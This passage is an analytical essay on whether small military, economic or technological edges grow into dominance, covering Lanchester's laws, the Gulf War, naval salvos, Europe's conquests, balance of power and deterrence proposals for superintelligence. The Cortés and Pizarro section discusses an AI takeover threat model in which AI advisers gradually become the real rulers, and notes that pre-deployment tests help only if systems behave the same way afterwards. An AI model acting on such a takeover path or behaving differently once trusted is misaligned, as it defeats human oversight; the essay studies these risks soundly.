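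Horwood and colleagues distinguish concentration from mass. During the Battle of Britain, Trafford Leigh-Mallory wanted to gather fighters into "Big Wings" before attacking. The wings took time to form up, often while flying away from the enemy, and left airfields exposed. Keith Park sent one or two squadrons at a time, which reached the bombers early and were hard for the German escorts to catch. Park's fighters were often outnumbered where they fought, but more of them found a target without being targeted themselves.

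Numbers and concentration can still matter despite these failures. A large battle consists of many small fights, and the side with more troops overall may have fewer in any one of them. The square law may still hold where everyone can shoot at everyone else, but it is a poor basis for predicting that a 10% edge will win a war.

### Biddle on technology and skill

The Lanchester equations treat each side's effectiveness as a fixed number, but in the 1991 Gulf War, effectiveness seems to have depended heavily on the other side's mistakes. A US-led coalition of 795,000 troops destroyed a large Iraqi army and lost only 240 people. The coalition's loss rate was less than a tenth of Israel's in its quick 1967 victory.

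The political scientist Stephen Biddle (1996), in *Victory Misunderstood*, argues that neither better technology nor better training alone can explain the low losses. Marines in tanks from the 1960s suffered no heavier losses than soldiers in the newest ones, and past armies that were much more skilled than their opponents had still lost more. Biddle argues that losses were so low because new weapons made the Iraqis' mistakes far more damaging than the same mistakes would once have been.

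The main evidence comes from the Battle of 73 Easting, where three American cavalry troops attacked an Iraqi brigade during a sandstorm and destroyed 113 armoured vehicles, losing only one to Iraqi fire. The Iraqis had put their tanks behind piles of loose sand, which revealed their positions and did not stop shells. Their forward observers failed to warn them of the attack. American tank crews could see through the storm with thermal sights. After weeks of bombing, Iraqi crews had learned to stay out of their vehicles.

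American researchers rebuilt the battle in a computer simulation and changed one thing at a time.

| Simulated battle | American vehicles lost |
|---|---|
| As it happened, with both Iraqi mistakes | 2 |
| Iraqis dig in properly but get no warning | 5 |
| Iraqis get a warning but don't dig in properly | about 2 |
| Iraqis correct both mistakes | almost 50 |
| No thermal sights, both mistakes | 16 |
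| No thermal sights, Iraqis get a warning | 39 |
| No thermal sights or control of the air, both mistakes | 40 |
| Americans arrive spread out, both mistakes | more than 25 |

When the Americans had all their technology, correcting one mistake barely helped the Iraqis, but when the Iraqis corrected both, the Americans lost about 45 more vehicles. Better defence therefore brought increasing returns, much as in Kremer's O-ring theory. When the Americans lacked thermal sights, correcting just one mistake made a large difference.

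The results also show that a fixed measure of effectiveness means little. The Iraqis lost 86 vehicles in the simulation of the historical battle. If those were all they had, the square law would imply that each American vehicle was about 28 times as effective as an Iraqi one. With both mistakes corrected, the Iraqis lost only about 30, and the same calculation implies that the two sides' vehicles were about equally effective, even though the weapons had not changed.

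Biddle concludes that advanced technology widens the gap between skilled and unskilled armies, but makes much less difference when both are skilled. Biddle's later book, *Military Power* (2004), applies the idea to modern land warfare in general. The necessary skills include using cover, spreading out, and combining infantry, tanks and artillery.

Daryl Press, one of several critics, argued that either technology or skill alone would have been enough. He cited Burqan, where Marines with older equipment defeated an Iraqi attack without loss, and Wadi Al Batin, where American tanks won even at short range. Biddle (1997), in *Commentary on "Victory Misunderstood"*, answers that Burqan was mainly a defensive battle, which is usually easier. He adds that at least 76 Iraqi tanks at Wadi Al Batin scored no more than 11 hits on American tanks, so the battle hardly tested the Americans against skilled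 defenders. Biddle also argues that Press explains only why the coalition won easily, when the puzzle is why its losses were so much lower than in earlier easy victories.

Thomas Keaney gave more weight to air power, while Thomas Mahnken and Barry Watts gave more weight to the coalition's better knowledge of what was happening. The Dupuy Institute's *Technology And The Human Factor In War* (2018) describes another view, that training, skill and dedication were the main cause and technology came second.

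The simulation is the strongest part of Biddle's case, but it covers one battle on open desert and depends on the programmers' assumptions. It also models the Iraqis as equal to American troops in everything except the two chosen mistakes. Real Iraqi crews made many other mistakes, so fixing those two would probably have helped them less than the table suggests.

### Missile salvos and drone swarms

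Lanchester's equations assume a steady exchange of fire, but warships with missiles may fire only a few times. In 1995 Wayne Hughes, an American naval analyst, published a model for such battles:

ships lost = (missiles fired at the fleet − missiles the fleet shoots down) / hits needed to disable a ship

Suppose two fleets each have ten identical ships. Each ship can fire four missiles at a time and shoot down three, and two hits disable it. If both fleets fire at once, each faces 40 missiles, shoots down 30, takes ten hits and loses five ships. A fleet that fires 10% more missiles scores 40% more hits, 14 instead of ten, because the enemy can still shoot down only 30.

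Firing first is worth even more. The first fleet to fire disables five enemy ships. The other five can fire only 20 missiles in return, and the first fleet shoots them all down. Its next salvo disables the rest. A slightly faster decision can therefore bring total victory without a loss, even when the fleets are otherwise identical. But if every ship could shoot down four missiles instead of three, firing first would make no difference, because neither fleet could hurt the other.

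Recent models of drone swarms also contain thresholds. *Scaling and Trade-offs in Multi-agent Autonomous Systems* (2026) simulates one swarm defending against another. If the defenders' weapons have too short a range, the attacking swarm fights as though it were 10 to 100 times larger. Near that threshold, slightly better weapons could decide the battle. The result applies only to the simulated scenario.

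An estimate of how many drones a defence needs can also be too low if it ignores the defenders' losses, which are central to Lanchester's equations. *Modeling Large-Scale Adversarial Swarm Engagements using Optimal Control* (2026) compares three ways of estimating how many defenders can stop 50 attackers that have longer-range weapons. The first gives 21, but only because defending drones keep diverting the attackers even after being shot down. The other two remove this error and give about 52 and 65.

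### What could change with many coordinated AI systems?

An AI system needs a drone, a gun or a missile to do any damage, so copying the software doesn't by itself add fighters. AI could still let a country field more weapons by removing the need for pilots and crews. Under the square law, doubling the number of drones in a battle quadruples fighting strength, while doubling each drone's accuracy only doubles it. Being able to build more drones may therefore matter more than having slightly better software.

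Well-coordinated AI systems might come closer to Lanchester's assumptions than soldiers do. At Kursk, having more soldiers did not mean firing more bullets. Drones that share everything they see could all attack the same part of the enemy's force, then switch targets as soon as one is destroyed. If AI made numbers matter more, a small lead in drones or coordination could have a larger effect than in past wars. An opponent could reduce the advantage of numbers by jamming the drones' communications or by hiding and spreading out its forces.

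AI might also help a force avoid mistakes like those the Iraqis made, such as failing to pass on a warning. If Biddle is right, a country that did this first could win very one-sided battles, but its advantage would shrink once its opponents became equally careful.

The Lanchester laws apply only where each side can destroy the other's forces. A company with more AI researchers may make discoveries sooner, but its researchers don't put a rival's researchers out of action, so the square law gives no reason to expect its lead to grow. Cyberattacks are a partial exception because they can disable computers the other side uses to defend itself or strike back, though finding a single weakness may matter more to the attackers than having greater numbers.

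Identical copies may also share a weakness. If soldiers make different mistakes, some may notice an attack that others miss and raise the alarm. If a thousand drones run the same software and it fails to recognise a decoy, they may all waste their weapons on the decoy. An opponent that finds such a flaw could defeat a much larger and generally more capable force.

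## Did small initial advantages give Europe its global dominance?

The Lanchester laws describe a single battle. Rivals who fight each other for centuries can get better at fighting, and some historians think this is how Europe came to dominate the world. In 900, western Europe was poor, violent and well behind the Middle East and China. By 1914, Europeans controlled, or had once controlled, 84% of the world's land outside Antarctica.

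Industry can't explain all of this. In *Why Did Europe Conquer the World?*, the economic historian Philip Hoffman (2015) points out that Europeans already controlled about 35% of the world's land by 1800, when the Industrial Revolution had hardly begun outside Britain. That figure is cautious, since his own calculations gave 36% to 51%, depending on how much of the land Europeans claimed in the Americas and Siberia they really controlled.

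### Where each theory starts

In *Guns, Germs, and Steel* (1997), Jared Diamond starts with geography. Eurasia had more plants and animals suitable for farming than the Americas did, and fewer barriers to their spread. Farming therefore began earlier there, and villages, herds and cities followed, in which diseases such as smallpox developed. Eurasians gradually became resistant to these diseases, but Native Americans did not. This helps explain why people from Eurasia conquered the Americas, but not why those people were Europeans. As Hoffman points out, the Chinese, Japanese, Ottomans and South Asians had the same advantages.

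Kenneth Pomeranz argues in *The Great Divergence* (2000) that the richest parts of China were about as prosperous as England until late in the 18th century. Both were running short of land. British industry could keep expanding because conveniently located coal replaced firewood, and because American plantations worked by enslaved people supplied cotton and sugar that Britain did not have to grow. But Pomeranz's argument begins when Europeans already held colonies. Hoffman notes in *Prices, the military revolution, and western Europe's comparative advantage in violence* (2011) that even historians who date Europe's economic lead this late accept that it had better military technology earlier.

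In *The Rise of Europe* (2005), Daron Acemoglu, Simon Johnson and James Robinson start their explanation with access to the Atlantic. Overseas trade enriched merchants in Britain and the Netherlands, where rulers were already relatively weak. The merchants used their wealth to win limits on royal power and safer property rights, which encouraged more trade. The Spanish and Portuguese crowns controlled overseas trade much more tightly, so it did less to change politics there.

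Geoffrey Parker's *The Military Revolution* (1988) starts with guns and fortresses that could withstand them. States needed larger and better-trained armies to hold or capture these fortresses, and more officials to pay and supply the troops. A state that fell behind risked defeat, so each state's improvements forced its rivals to respond.

| Theory | Initial difference | What made it grow |
|---|---|---|
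| Diamond | Useful plants and animals | Earlier farming, denser populations and resistance to disease |
| Pomeranz | Convenient coal and American colonies | Relief from the shortage of land |
| Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson | Atlantic ports and fairly weak kings | Merchants' wealth and political power |
| Parker | Guns and new fortresses | An arms race between states |
| Hoffman | Many rival states instead of one empire | Learning from repeated wars |

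None of these theories assumes that Europeans were better thinkers. They can all be partly right, because they cover different periods. Diamond's begins about 10,000 years ago, while Pomeranz's mainly concerns the decades around 1800.

### Hoffman's tournament

Parker's arms race alone doesn't explain Europe's lead, because other regions fought constantly too. Armies in 18th-century India quickly adopted new weapons, but most of the innovations came from Europe. Hoffman explains the difference with a model of a tournament, in which rivals spend heavily for a chance at a prize.

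The prize might be territory, trade, glory or victory over a religious enemy. A ruler who wants to compete first has to set up an army and a tax system, at a fixed cost b. The ruler then chooses how many resources, z, to put into the war. Each unit has a political cost, c, which is high if taxpayers are likely to revolt. If the prize is worth P and a ruler's chance of winning equals their share of all the resources spent, ruler 1 expects to gain

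P × z₁ / (z₁ + z₂) − c₁ × z₁ − b

If ruler 2 has the higher political cost, both rulers fight only when P is at least b × (1 + c₂/c₁)². They then spend a total of P / (c₁ + c₂). The table shows the results for a prize of 100 and a fixed cost of 20.

| Political costs of the two rulers | Result | Total spent on fighting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | War, with equal chances | 50 |
| 1 and 1.1 | War, with a 52% chance for the first ruler | 48 |
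| 1 and 1.5 | The second ruler stays out | 0 |
| 4 and 4 | War, with equal chances | 12.5 |

A small advantage does not decide the contest, but once a ruler's political costs are about 24% higher than the rival's, fighting isn't worth the fixed cost and the contest ends. Heavy spending therefore requires closely matched rivals who can both raise money easily.

Military technology improved mainly because rulers kept what worked and copied what had worked for their enemies. During and after the Hundred Years War, for example, the French developed lighter cannons that could travel and fire on the same carriage. Their invasion of Italy in 1494 shocked Italian architects into redesigning fortresses. More spending meant more chances to learn. If each unit spent had a 1% chance of producing a useful improvement, a war that cost 50 units would have about a 40% chance of producing at least one, compared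 with 12% for a war that cost 12.5 units.

European rulers behaved much as the model requires. The main powers were at war 71% of the time in the second half of the 16th century and 29% of the time in the second half of the 18th. In the 1780s, military spending, including payments on war debts, took more than 7% of national income in France and 12% in Britain. The palace of Versailles cost less than 2% of Louis XIV's tax revenue. Kings enjoyed the glory of war while their subjects paid most of the cost. Between 1498 and 1789, no major western European monarch lost the throne after defeat in a foreign war.

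The tournament widened the gap between Europe and other regions without making any one European state dominant. In terms of the gap equation, ideas spread quickly enough among European rivals to keep the gaps between them small, but spread more slowly to the rest of the world.

Nicola Gennaioli and Hans-Joachim Voth describe a process that could also widen gaps within Europe (abstract in Marginal Revolution's *State capacity and military conflict*, 2014). When money matters little in war, the threat of attack discourages rulers from building strong states. Once money becomes decisive, united countries invest in collecting taxes while divided ones give up competing, so a modest difference in internal unity can become a large one in military power.

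### Why the tournament did not last elsewhere

Hoffman's theory requires four conditions: frequent war, heavy military spending, reliance on gunpowder instead of older weapons, and few obstacles to adopting new methods. In a passage quoted by Insight Turkey, Hoffman argues that only western Europe met all four without interruption from 1400 onwards.

China usually had one government and no neighbour of similar size. Its most dangerous enemies were nomads on horseback, who had no cities to besiege and could ride away from infantry. Mounted archers were more useful against them than cannons or early muskets. China's taxes were also low. Relative to wages, France's military spending per person in the 1770s was at least 2.4 times China's, and Britain's at least 3.2 times.

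Japan's warlords fought each other with guns in the 16th century, but the country was largely at peace after the Tokugawa shoguns unified it in the early 17th. India had frequent wars, but its rulers found it politically difficult to raise money, as in the last row of the table. The Ottomans made excellent cannons in the early 16th century, but they collected less tax than their western rivals and spent much of it on cavalry and galleys.

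Changes within these countries support the theory. One of the most important gunpowder tactics was volley fire, in which rows of soldiers take turns shooting while the others reload. Chinese armies used it in the late 14th century, when the Ming dynasty was fighting to establish itself, and Japanese armies perhaps in the 1570s, during the civil wars. Europeans adopted it only in the 1590s. Europe kept improving its gunpowder technology for longer, though it did not start with a lead in every part of it.

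An EH.Net reviewer of *Why Did Europe Conquer the World?* found the argument about China convincing but noted that economic historians disagree about when China began to stagnate. The theory does not itself explain why Europe had so many rival states. Hoffman attributes this to political history, since the fall of Rome left western Europe without strong governments, while China had formed a powerful empire early on. He suggests that if Charlemagne's heirs had held his empire together and the Mongols had not conquered China, we might now be asking why China conquered the world.

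### What the price of a cannon shows

If competition produced steady learning, European gunmakers should have become more productive. In the 2011 article, Hoffman tests this by comparing the price of weapons with the cost of the labour, metal, wood and equipment needed to make them. If a cannon gets cheaper while these costs stay the same, its makers must be getting more from the same inputs.

| Product or sector | Period | Productivity growth per year |
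|---|---|---|
| Early handguns, Frankfurt | 1399–1431 | 3.0% |
| Artillery, England | 1382–1439 | 1.4% |
| Pistols, England | 1556–1706 | 0.8% |
| Artillery, France | 1463–1785 | 0.6% |
| Muskets, France | 1475–1792 | 0.1% |
| Farming, England | Before industrialisation | 0.2–0.3% |
| Whole economy, Britain | Industrial Revolution | 0.1–0.35% |

French gunmakers' productivity grew 0.6% a year between 1463 and 1785, so by the end they could make about seven times as much artillery from the same inputs. Most long-run rates of productivity growth before industrialisation were no higher than 0.1% a year.

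The rate for French muskets is low enough that it could be due to chance, but it leaves out improvements in quality. Later muskets fired faster and failed less often, and bayonets let armies replace pikemen with musketeers. Hoffman estimates that the French infantry's successful shots per soldier rose from one every five minutes around 1600 to two a minute around 1750.

The evidence that Asia fell behind is much weaker. There are too few Asian prices to calculate growth rates. Relative to food, Chinese muskets in the early 17th century cost about three to nine times as much as French and English ones. But these figures rest on two Chinese prices, one of which may be for a special weapon. Food was also expensive in Europe, which makes European guns look cheap by this measure. In silver, the ordinary Chinese musket cost only 1.3 to 2 times as much. Indian guns in 1819 cost more than British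 ones relative to food but less in silver.

Hoffman relies more on the movement of experts. In 1565, some 2,000 Portuguese renegades and mercenaries were reportedly in India, where they and other Europeans sold weapons and taught tactics. Jesuits helped Chinese emperors make better cannons, although Chinese craftsmen did the casting. Little such expertise travelled the other way. This is good evidence that European knowledge of guns was valuable, but it doesn't show how large Europe's lead was.

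### Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso

Hoffman's process took centuries, but some conquests took only a few years. In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (AI Impacts, 2020), Daniel Kokotajlo uses three of them to argue that a small group with somewhat better technology and strategy can occasionally take over a far larger society, even if the group is divided and starts out knowing little about that society. He concludes that a small AI takeover is less implausible than people sometimes think.

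Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men and took the Aztec emperor hostage. When the Spanish authorities sent a force twice the size of his to arrest him, Cortés defeated it and recruited the survivors. The Aztecs drove him out of their capital, Tenochtitlan, in 1520, but he returned with allies and captured it the next year. In Peru in 1532, Francisco Pizarro surprised the emperor Atahualpa's guard of 5,000 to 6,000 men and took Atahualpa prisoner. Afonso de Albuquerque captured several ports to try to give Portugal control of Indian Ocean trade.

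| | Mexico, 1519–21 | Peru, 1532–33 | Indian Ocean, 1506–13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| European force | About 500 at first, 900 to 1,000 in the final campaign | 167 or 168 | Usually about 1,000 |
| Local allies | 75,000 to 200,000 in the final campaign | None when Pizarro seized the emperor, many later | Several local groups |
| Epidemics | Smallpox in late 1520, before the final siege | A deadly epidemic before Pizarro arrived | No help to the Portuguese |
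| Main equipment | Swords, horses, cannons and 13 armed boats | Swords, lances and horses | Armed ships, cannons and forts |
| Political opening | Many cities resented Aztec rule | A civil war was just ending | Local rulers were often rivals |

Kokotajlo argues that equipment alone can't explain these victories. He doubts that 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them all his weapons and trained them, even though they would have known the country better. He thinks the conquerors also needed the strategic and diplomatic cunning they had gained through experience. For example, they knew when they could break a promise, while Atahualpa's court failed to foresee that Pizarro would kidnap him.

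Existing systems of government also greatly amplified the Spanish advantage in Mexico and Peru. The Aztec and Inca empires already had officials who collected tribute and organised labour, so anyone who took over at the top could use this system without building one. The ransom of the Inca ruler Atahualpa alone came to 13 tons of silver and more than six tons of gold. In the 1570s, about 150,000 people of Spanish ancestry lived among 8 to 10 million Native Americans in Spanish America. Europeans had much more trouble conquering less centralised peoples, such as the nomads of the North American plains.

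### How much was disease, and how much was allies?

Matthew Barnett objected in the comments that disease was the main cause, citing estimates that smallpox killed 60% to 90% of the Inca population within a few years. Kokotajlo replied that even a 90% loss would have left the Spaniards vastly outnumbered. But an epidemic can also weaken a state by destroying its chain of command and leaving survivors sick or hungry. Smallpox killed the new Aztec ruler months before the final siege.

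The timing suggests that disease played a more limited role. Cortés had seized the emperor and won the Tlaxcalans as his most important allies before smallpox reached Tenochtitlan. Disease also killed many Tlaxcalans, and enough Aztec warriors survived to hold the city through a three-month siege. In Peru, however, an epidemic had killed the previous emperor and helped start the civil war, although historians doubt that it was smallpox. The Portuguese gained nothing from disease in Asia. Kokotajlo first responded to the criticism by limiting the claim to times of chaos, but withdrew that limit after reading more history. The limit still seems sensible for Peru.

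Local allies are a more serious objection to crediting the conquest to a small group of Europeans. In the figures Hoffman uses for the final campaign in Mexico, 904 Europeans fought alongside about 75,000 Native Americans, making up little more than 1% of the army. Hoffman answers that these allies could not defeat the Aztecs alone and joined Cortés because his weapons could break the Aztec lines. Their choice is therefore evidence that the weapons mattered. But when two large sides are closely matched, a small additional force can decide the result even if it could not beat either side alone.

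In *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003), the historian Matthew Restall treats the idea that a few exceptional men conquered the Americas as a myth. Cortés's methods, including capturing a ruler and turning local groups against each other, were standard practice among Spaniards. Restall gives more weight to disease, divisions among Native Americans and steel swords. He also points out that the conquest remained incomplete long after Spain declared it finished.

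Kokotajlo and Restall agree that the conquerors were probably not geniuses. If the conquerors' methods were standard, that supports Kokotajlo's emphasis on experience. Over half of Pizarro's men had probably fought Native Americans before, while Atahualpa's court had never dealt with Spaniards. But experience is different from a cognitive edge, because someone can know more about their situation than a rival does without thinking any better.

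The Incas soon learned how to fight the Spanish. When they rebelled in 1536, they destroyed four columns of Spanish reinforcements, but they could not retake Cuzco, where 190 Spaniards and their local allies held out for a year against an army of more than 100,000. Surprise and inexperience can explain how Pizarro captured Atahualpa, but not why this siege failed. By then, horses, steel, allies and help from other Spanish colonies probably mattered more.

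But armies across Eurasia had horses and steel, so these don't explain why the conquerors were European. Pizarro's victory is therefore weak evidence for the effects of Europe's gunpowder tournament. Europeans stood out more for having ships that could cross the Atlantic and reasons to make the voyage.

### Sharman on European weakness

The political scientist J. C. Sharman rejects most of the military explanation for the period before industrialisation. In *Myths of military revolution* (2018), Sharman argues that the changes Parker describes in Europe were absent from expeditions overseas. Large, drilled armies fought in Flanders and Germany, while small and often semi-private bands went to Asia, Africa and the Americas. Sharman thinks these bands succeeded mainly by finding local allies and deferring to powerful rulers.

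Sharman extended the argument in *Empires of the Weak* (2019). Outside the Americas, Europeans mostly held small coastal settlements, according to StrategyPage's *Challenging the Idea of European Military Prowess in the Age of Expansion*. Meanwhile, the Ottomans, Mughals and Chinese were building much larger land empires. Kinkel (2019) explains in a review of the book that European trade in Asia and Africa depended on local goodwill. Europeans also lost important battles. They had costly failures in North Africa and lost Mombasa, a Portuguese port in East Africa, to the Omanis in 1698, according to the review in Asian Review of Books.

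Kokotajlo answers the charge of choosing only successful cases by arguing that there weren't many failed attempts. Some failures weaken this defence. Afonso's own attack on the port of Aden failed in 1513. Pánfilo de Narváez, who led the force sent to arrest Cortés, had much the same equipment and background as Cortés, but when he later took about 300 men into Florida, only four survived.

Sharman's argument is less convincing about ships and forts. Afonso captured Malacca, in what is now Malaysia, from a force nearly 20 times as large as his own. In 1568, the Portuguese fort there withstood attackers who outnumbered its defenders ten to one. Hoffman considers such forts almost impossible to capture while ships could supply them. Asian rulers who drew most of their income from land may also have had little reason to fight for the sea. Europeans could therefore dominate some trade routes while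 still needing permission to trade inland.

Europeans began large conquests in India only in the second half of the 18th century. By then, lighter European artillery and experienced officers had made gunpowder more effective on Indian battlefields. Hoffman's account of slowly accumulating military skill explains this later period better than it explains the first voyages.

### What one course of history can prove

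Neither resistance to smallpox nor constant war can explain Europe's global dominance by itself. All of Eurasia had the resistance, and India was also constantly at war but did not lead in gunpowder technology.

Showing that a proposed cause was necessary is much harder. Hoffman compares western Europe with a handful of other powers and uses four conditions to explain the difference between them. Each condition can be present or absent, which makes 16 combinations, and a handful of cases leaves most of them untested. A historian who already knows the result can also choose conditions that fit it. Evidence from within each region, such as Japan's progress during its civil wars, is therefore worth more than the overall comparison.

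The three conquests prove that a few hundred people can sometimes take control of an empire of millions, but they don't show how often this happens. Finding that out would require a list of all similar expeditions, including the forgotten failures, just as studies of pioneering firms had to count those that went bankrupt.

These cases are an even weaker guide to how often an AI system could do the same. Kokotajlo suggests that the conflict might be between two groups of people, one of which has AI advisers that gradually become the real rulers. This would resemble the conquest of Mexico, where most of the people fighting for Cortés were Native Americans. Such a takeover would require a divided society and people who misjudge the AI systems they depend on, as the Tlaxcalans misjudged the Spaniards, who later broke their treaties and ruled them too. The Aztecs had no warning of what Spaniards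 usually did. People can test AI systems for years before relying on them, but those tests help only if the systems behave the same way afterwards.

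## Do rivals combine against a leader before it dominates?

Cortés's local allies joined forces against the strongest state in their region and helped an outsider take its place. When a contest has more than two sides, alliances can matter more than initial strength.

Suppose a leader has 30% of all military strength and seven equal rivals have 10% each. The table shows the results under Lanchester's two laws if they fight to the end.

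| The leader's opponents | Result under the square law | Result under the linear law |
|---|---|---|
| All seven together | They win with 63 left | They win with 40 left |
| Four together | They win with 26 left | They win with 10 left |
| Three together | Both sides are destroyed | Both sides are destroyed |
| All seven, one after another | The leader wins with 14 left | The leader defeats three and has nothing left |

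Four rivals can outmatch the leader, but only if they unite in time. If the leader can add each defeated rival's resources to its own without losing much in the fighting, it has 50% of the total after absorbing two, and the rest can no longer outmatch it even together. Davidson's point that a bloc needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest relies on the same arithmetic.

Each rival also has a reason to leave the fighting to others. Suppose a leader has seven rivals and any four of them can stop it. Each rival loses 10 if the leader wins and 4 if it fights. If one rival thinks each of the other six is as likely to fight as not, its own choice matters only when exactly three of them fight, which has a 31% chance. Fighting therefore prevents an average loss of about 3.1 but brings a certain loss of 4, so the rival stays out. If all seven reason this way, the leader wins and each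 loses 10, whereas each would have lost only 4 if all had fought. A leader's only rival doesn't have this reason to stay out, because nobody else will do the fighting.

### Balance-of-power theory outside Europe

According to balance-of-power theory, states usually overcome this problem. The political scientist Kenneth Waltz, who developed the best-known version of the theory, restated it in *Structural Realism after the Cold War* (2000). No higher authority protects states from one another, so when one becomes too strong, the others build up their own forces or form alliances. Waltz's examples are the coalitions against Charles V, Louis XIV, Napoleon, Wilhelm II and Hitler. He concedes that the theory cannot predict when a lost balance will return, which makes it hard to refute.

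All of those examples come from modern Europe, where the theory originated. Wohlforth, Little and colleagues (2007) tested the theory on other systems of states in *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History*. A companion book by Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth (2007), *The Balance of Power in World History*, has eight case studies, including Assyria and its neighbours, the Greek cities facing Persia, the rise of Rome, ancient India and China, the Americas before and after Columbus, and East Asia from 1300 to 1900. Single states repeatedly came to dominate most of their systems. Greek resistance helped stop Persia from conquering Greece, but the sea between them was also an important obstacle.

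Kaufman and colleagues give several reasons why balancing can fail. States leave the work of balancing to others or join the likely winner for a share of the gains. They may not know which rising power is the real danger, and an alliance against one may help another. Copying the leader's reforms would also restore the balance, but such reforms often threaten powerful people at home, who resist them.

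Many of these cases are famous because an empire won, which could make balancing look weaker than it usually is. But Waltz claimed that the tendency holds in every age, and several long-lasting exceptions are strong evidence against that. In *The Balance of Power in the Balance*, Nexon (2009) reviewed four books, including the one by Kaufman and colleagues, and found that together they gave strong reason to doubt that balance is the normal condition.

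### How Qin conquered China

In ancient China, balancing worked for more than three centuries before it failed. Victoria Tin-bor Hui, in *Toward a Dynamic Theory of International Politics*, counts six failed bids by five states to dominate the others before Qin conquered every rival by 221 BC. One successful bid is enough to end a balance, so even if each of these seven bids had a 90% chance of failing, the balance would survive all of them only about 48% of the time.

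Qin was originally weaker than its main rivals. From 356 BC it removed nobles from government, conscripted and taxed its people directly, and rewarded soldiers with land. Most of these methods came from other states, but Qin applied them more thoroughly. Qin started 51 of the 95 wars involving great powers between 356 and 221 BC.

Alliances responded to only eight of those 51 wars. Qin defeated or broke up five of the alliances, and the other three did not beat it decisively enough to stop its rise. Meanwhile, its six rivals attacked one another in 27 of the 95 wars. For decades another state, Qi, looked at least as dangerous as Qin. Qin became clearly the main threat only after an alliance crushed Qi in 284 BC, and by then the other states were much weaker.

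Qin also split its opponents by offering them things they wanted. In 312 BC it promised Chu 600 *li* of land (a *li* is about half a kilometre) if Chu would abandon its alliance with Qi. Chu agreed, but Qin gave it only six *li*. Chu attacked Qin in revenge, without help from Qi, and lost.

Hui argues that would-be conquerors in Europe often weakened themselves by relying on mercenaries, expensive loans and the sale of public offices. If so, Europe's balance of power depended partly on these poor methods, as well as on coalitions.

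Whether rivals combine also depends on the kind of power the leader has. Levy and Thompson (2010), in *Balancing on Land and at Sea*, studied alliances over the last five centuries. States often united against a dominant power on the European continent, but much less often against the leading sea power. When naval power was more concentrated in one country, fewer and smaller coalitions formed against it, and more states allied with it than against it. Levy and Thompson argue that this is because sea powers want access to markets more than they want other great powers' territory.

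### Antitrust, shared standards and free products

Companies can't lawfully agree to drive a stronger competitor out of business. Antitrust enforcement partly substitutes for a coalition of rivals, and it largely solves the free-rider problem because the government pays for the case.

Antitrust action is slow. The US government sued Google over its dominance in search in October 2020. A judge ruled against Google in August 2024 and decided on remedies in September 2025, nearly five years after the case began. The judge banned exclusive contracts, including ones for Google's AI assistant Gemini, and ordered Google to share some search data with rivals, but did not make it sell its Chrome browser. By comparison, Anthropic went from well behind OpenAI in revenue to ahead of it in seven months.

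Companies that are behind can also share a standard, as JVC did with its VHS format, or give away something close to what the leader sells. After Apple launched the iPhone in 2007, Google offered phone makers its Android system for free, and most of the world's smartphones now use it. This limited Apple's share. But as with Cortés's allies, joining forces against one leader helped create another, and Google became so powerful that the European Commission fined it about €4.3 billion over Android in 2018.

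Both methods are common in AI. When OpenAI was ahead, Meta released its Llama models for anyone to download. It could afford to because it earns its money from advertising. In late 2024 Anthropic published a standard for connecting AI models to other software, and OpenAI and Google adopted it within months. Such standards make it easier for customers to switch suppliers. Free models keep the leader's prices down, but they don't give a follower the chips to run them on a large scale.

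### Would threats of sabotage stop a bid for dominance?

In 2025 the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang proposed a way for rivals to stop a leader without forming a coalition. They expect that if one country came close to building superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly all mental tasks), others would sabotage the project to avoid being dominated. Fear of sabotage could stop every country from trying. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction" (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

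Attacks would start with secret interference in a model's training and could escalate through open cyberattacks to the bombing of data centres. To make the arrangement safer, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang suggest that governments explain in advance how they would respond to different actions, build data centres far from cities, and let rivals see enough of their work to avoid false alarms.

This would avoid free riding, because one capable country could act alone, but that country would have to know when to act. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* argues that rivals' progress is harder to see than the proposal assumes. Satellites can find a large data centre but can't show what its models can do. The two refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis came from models that outsiders could not use.

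Even good spying could produce mostly false alarms. Suppose one large AI project in 50 is a real bid for dominance. If spies correctly identify 90% of real bids but also mistake 10% of ordinary projects for bids, only about 16% of their warnings are correct, so a government that attacked after every warning would usually hit an ordinary project.

Timing is a related difficulty. *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, points out that deterrence requires some level of progress that rivals can detect and interrupt before superintelligence arrives. If rivals took three months to detect a breakthrough and decide what to do, they would have to set this red line at least three months short of the danger. That is about 3.5 points on Epoch AI's index at the recent rate of progress, or 7 points if progress were twice as fast.

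Sabotage may also fail. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) questions how vulnerable a large, state-backed project would be to cyberattack, and expects better surveillance to make secret sabotage harder. If only missile attacks remained possible, deterrence would become dangerously unstable. Destroying a data centre leaves the researchers' knowledge and any copies of the software intact. A yearly attack that set a project back three months would slow it by only a quarter.

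Unlike nuclear deterrence, which lets a country wait until it is attacked before it retaliates, MAIM would also require a country to strike before anyone had harmed it, on evidence that the other side would probably dispute. More participants would add to the danger. If each of five countries had a 5% chance per year of attacking by mistake, the chance of at least one such attack each year would be about 23%.

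Peter Wildeford is also sceptical in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) defend the proposal in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. They argue that no superpower would stand by while a rival turned its AI lead into a permanent advantage, so threats of sabotage are likely whether or not anyone recommends them. Their argument is a good reason to prepare for such threats and make them less dangerous, but it is weaker evidence that the threats would stop a determined and well-defended project.

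A coalition could instead agree on limits and enforce them together. MIRI cites a 2023 article in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first researchers to warn about superintelligence, called for an international halt to the most advanced AI development. Under his proposal, countries in the agreement would have to be willing to bomb a data centre that violated it. A shared rule would make it clearer what counts as a violation, but states would have to agree on it and then risk a war to enforce it.

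### Export controls and attempts at pacing

The most important coalition in AI so far has formed around the leading country. The United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China in October 2022, and Japan and the Netherlands added controls on equipment in 2023. Levy and Thompson found a similar pattern at sea, where more states sided with the leading naval power than against it.

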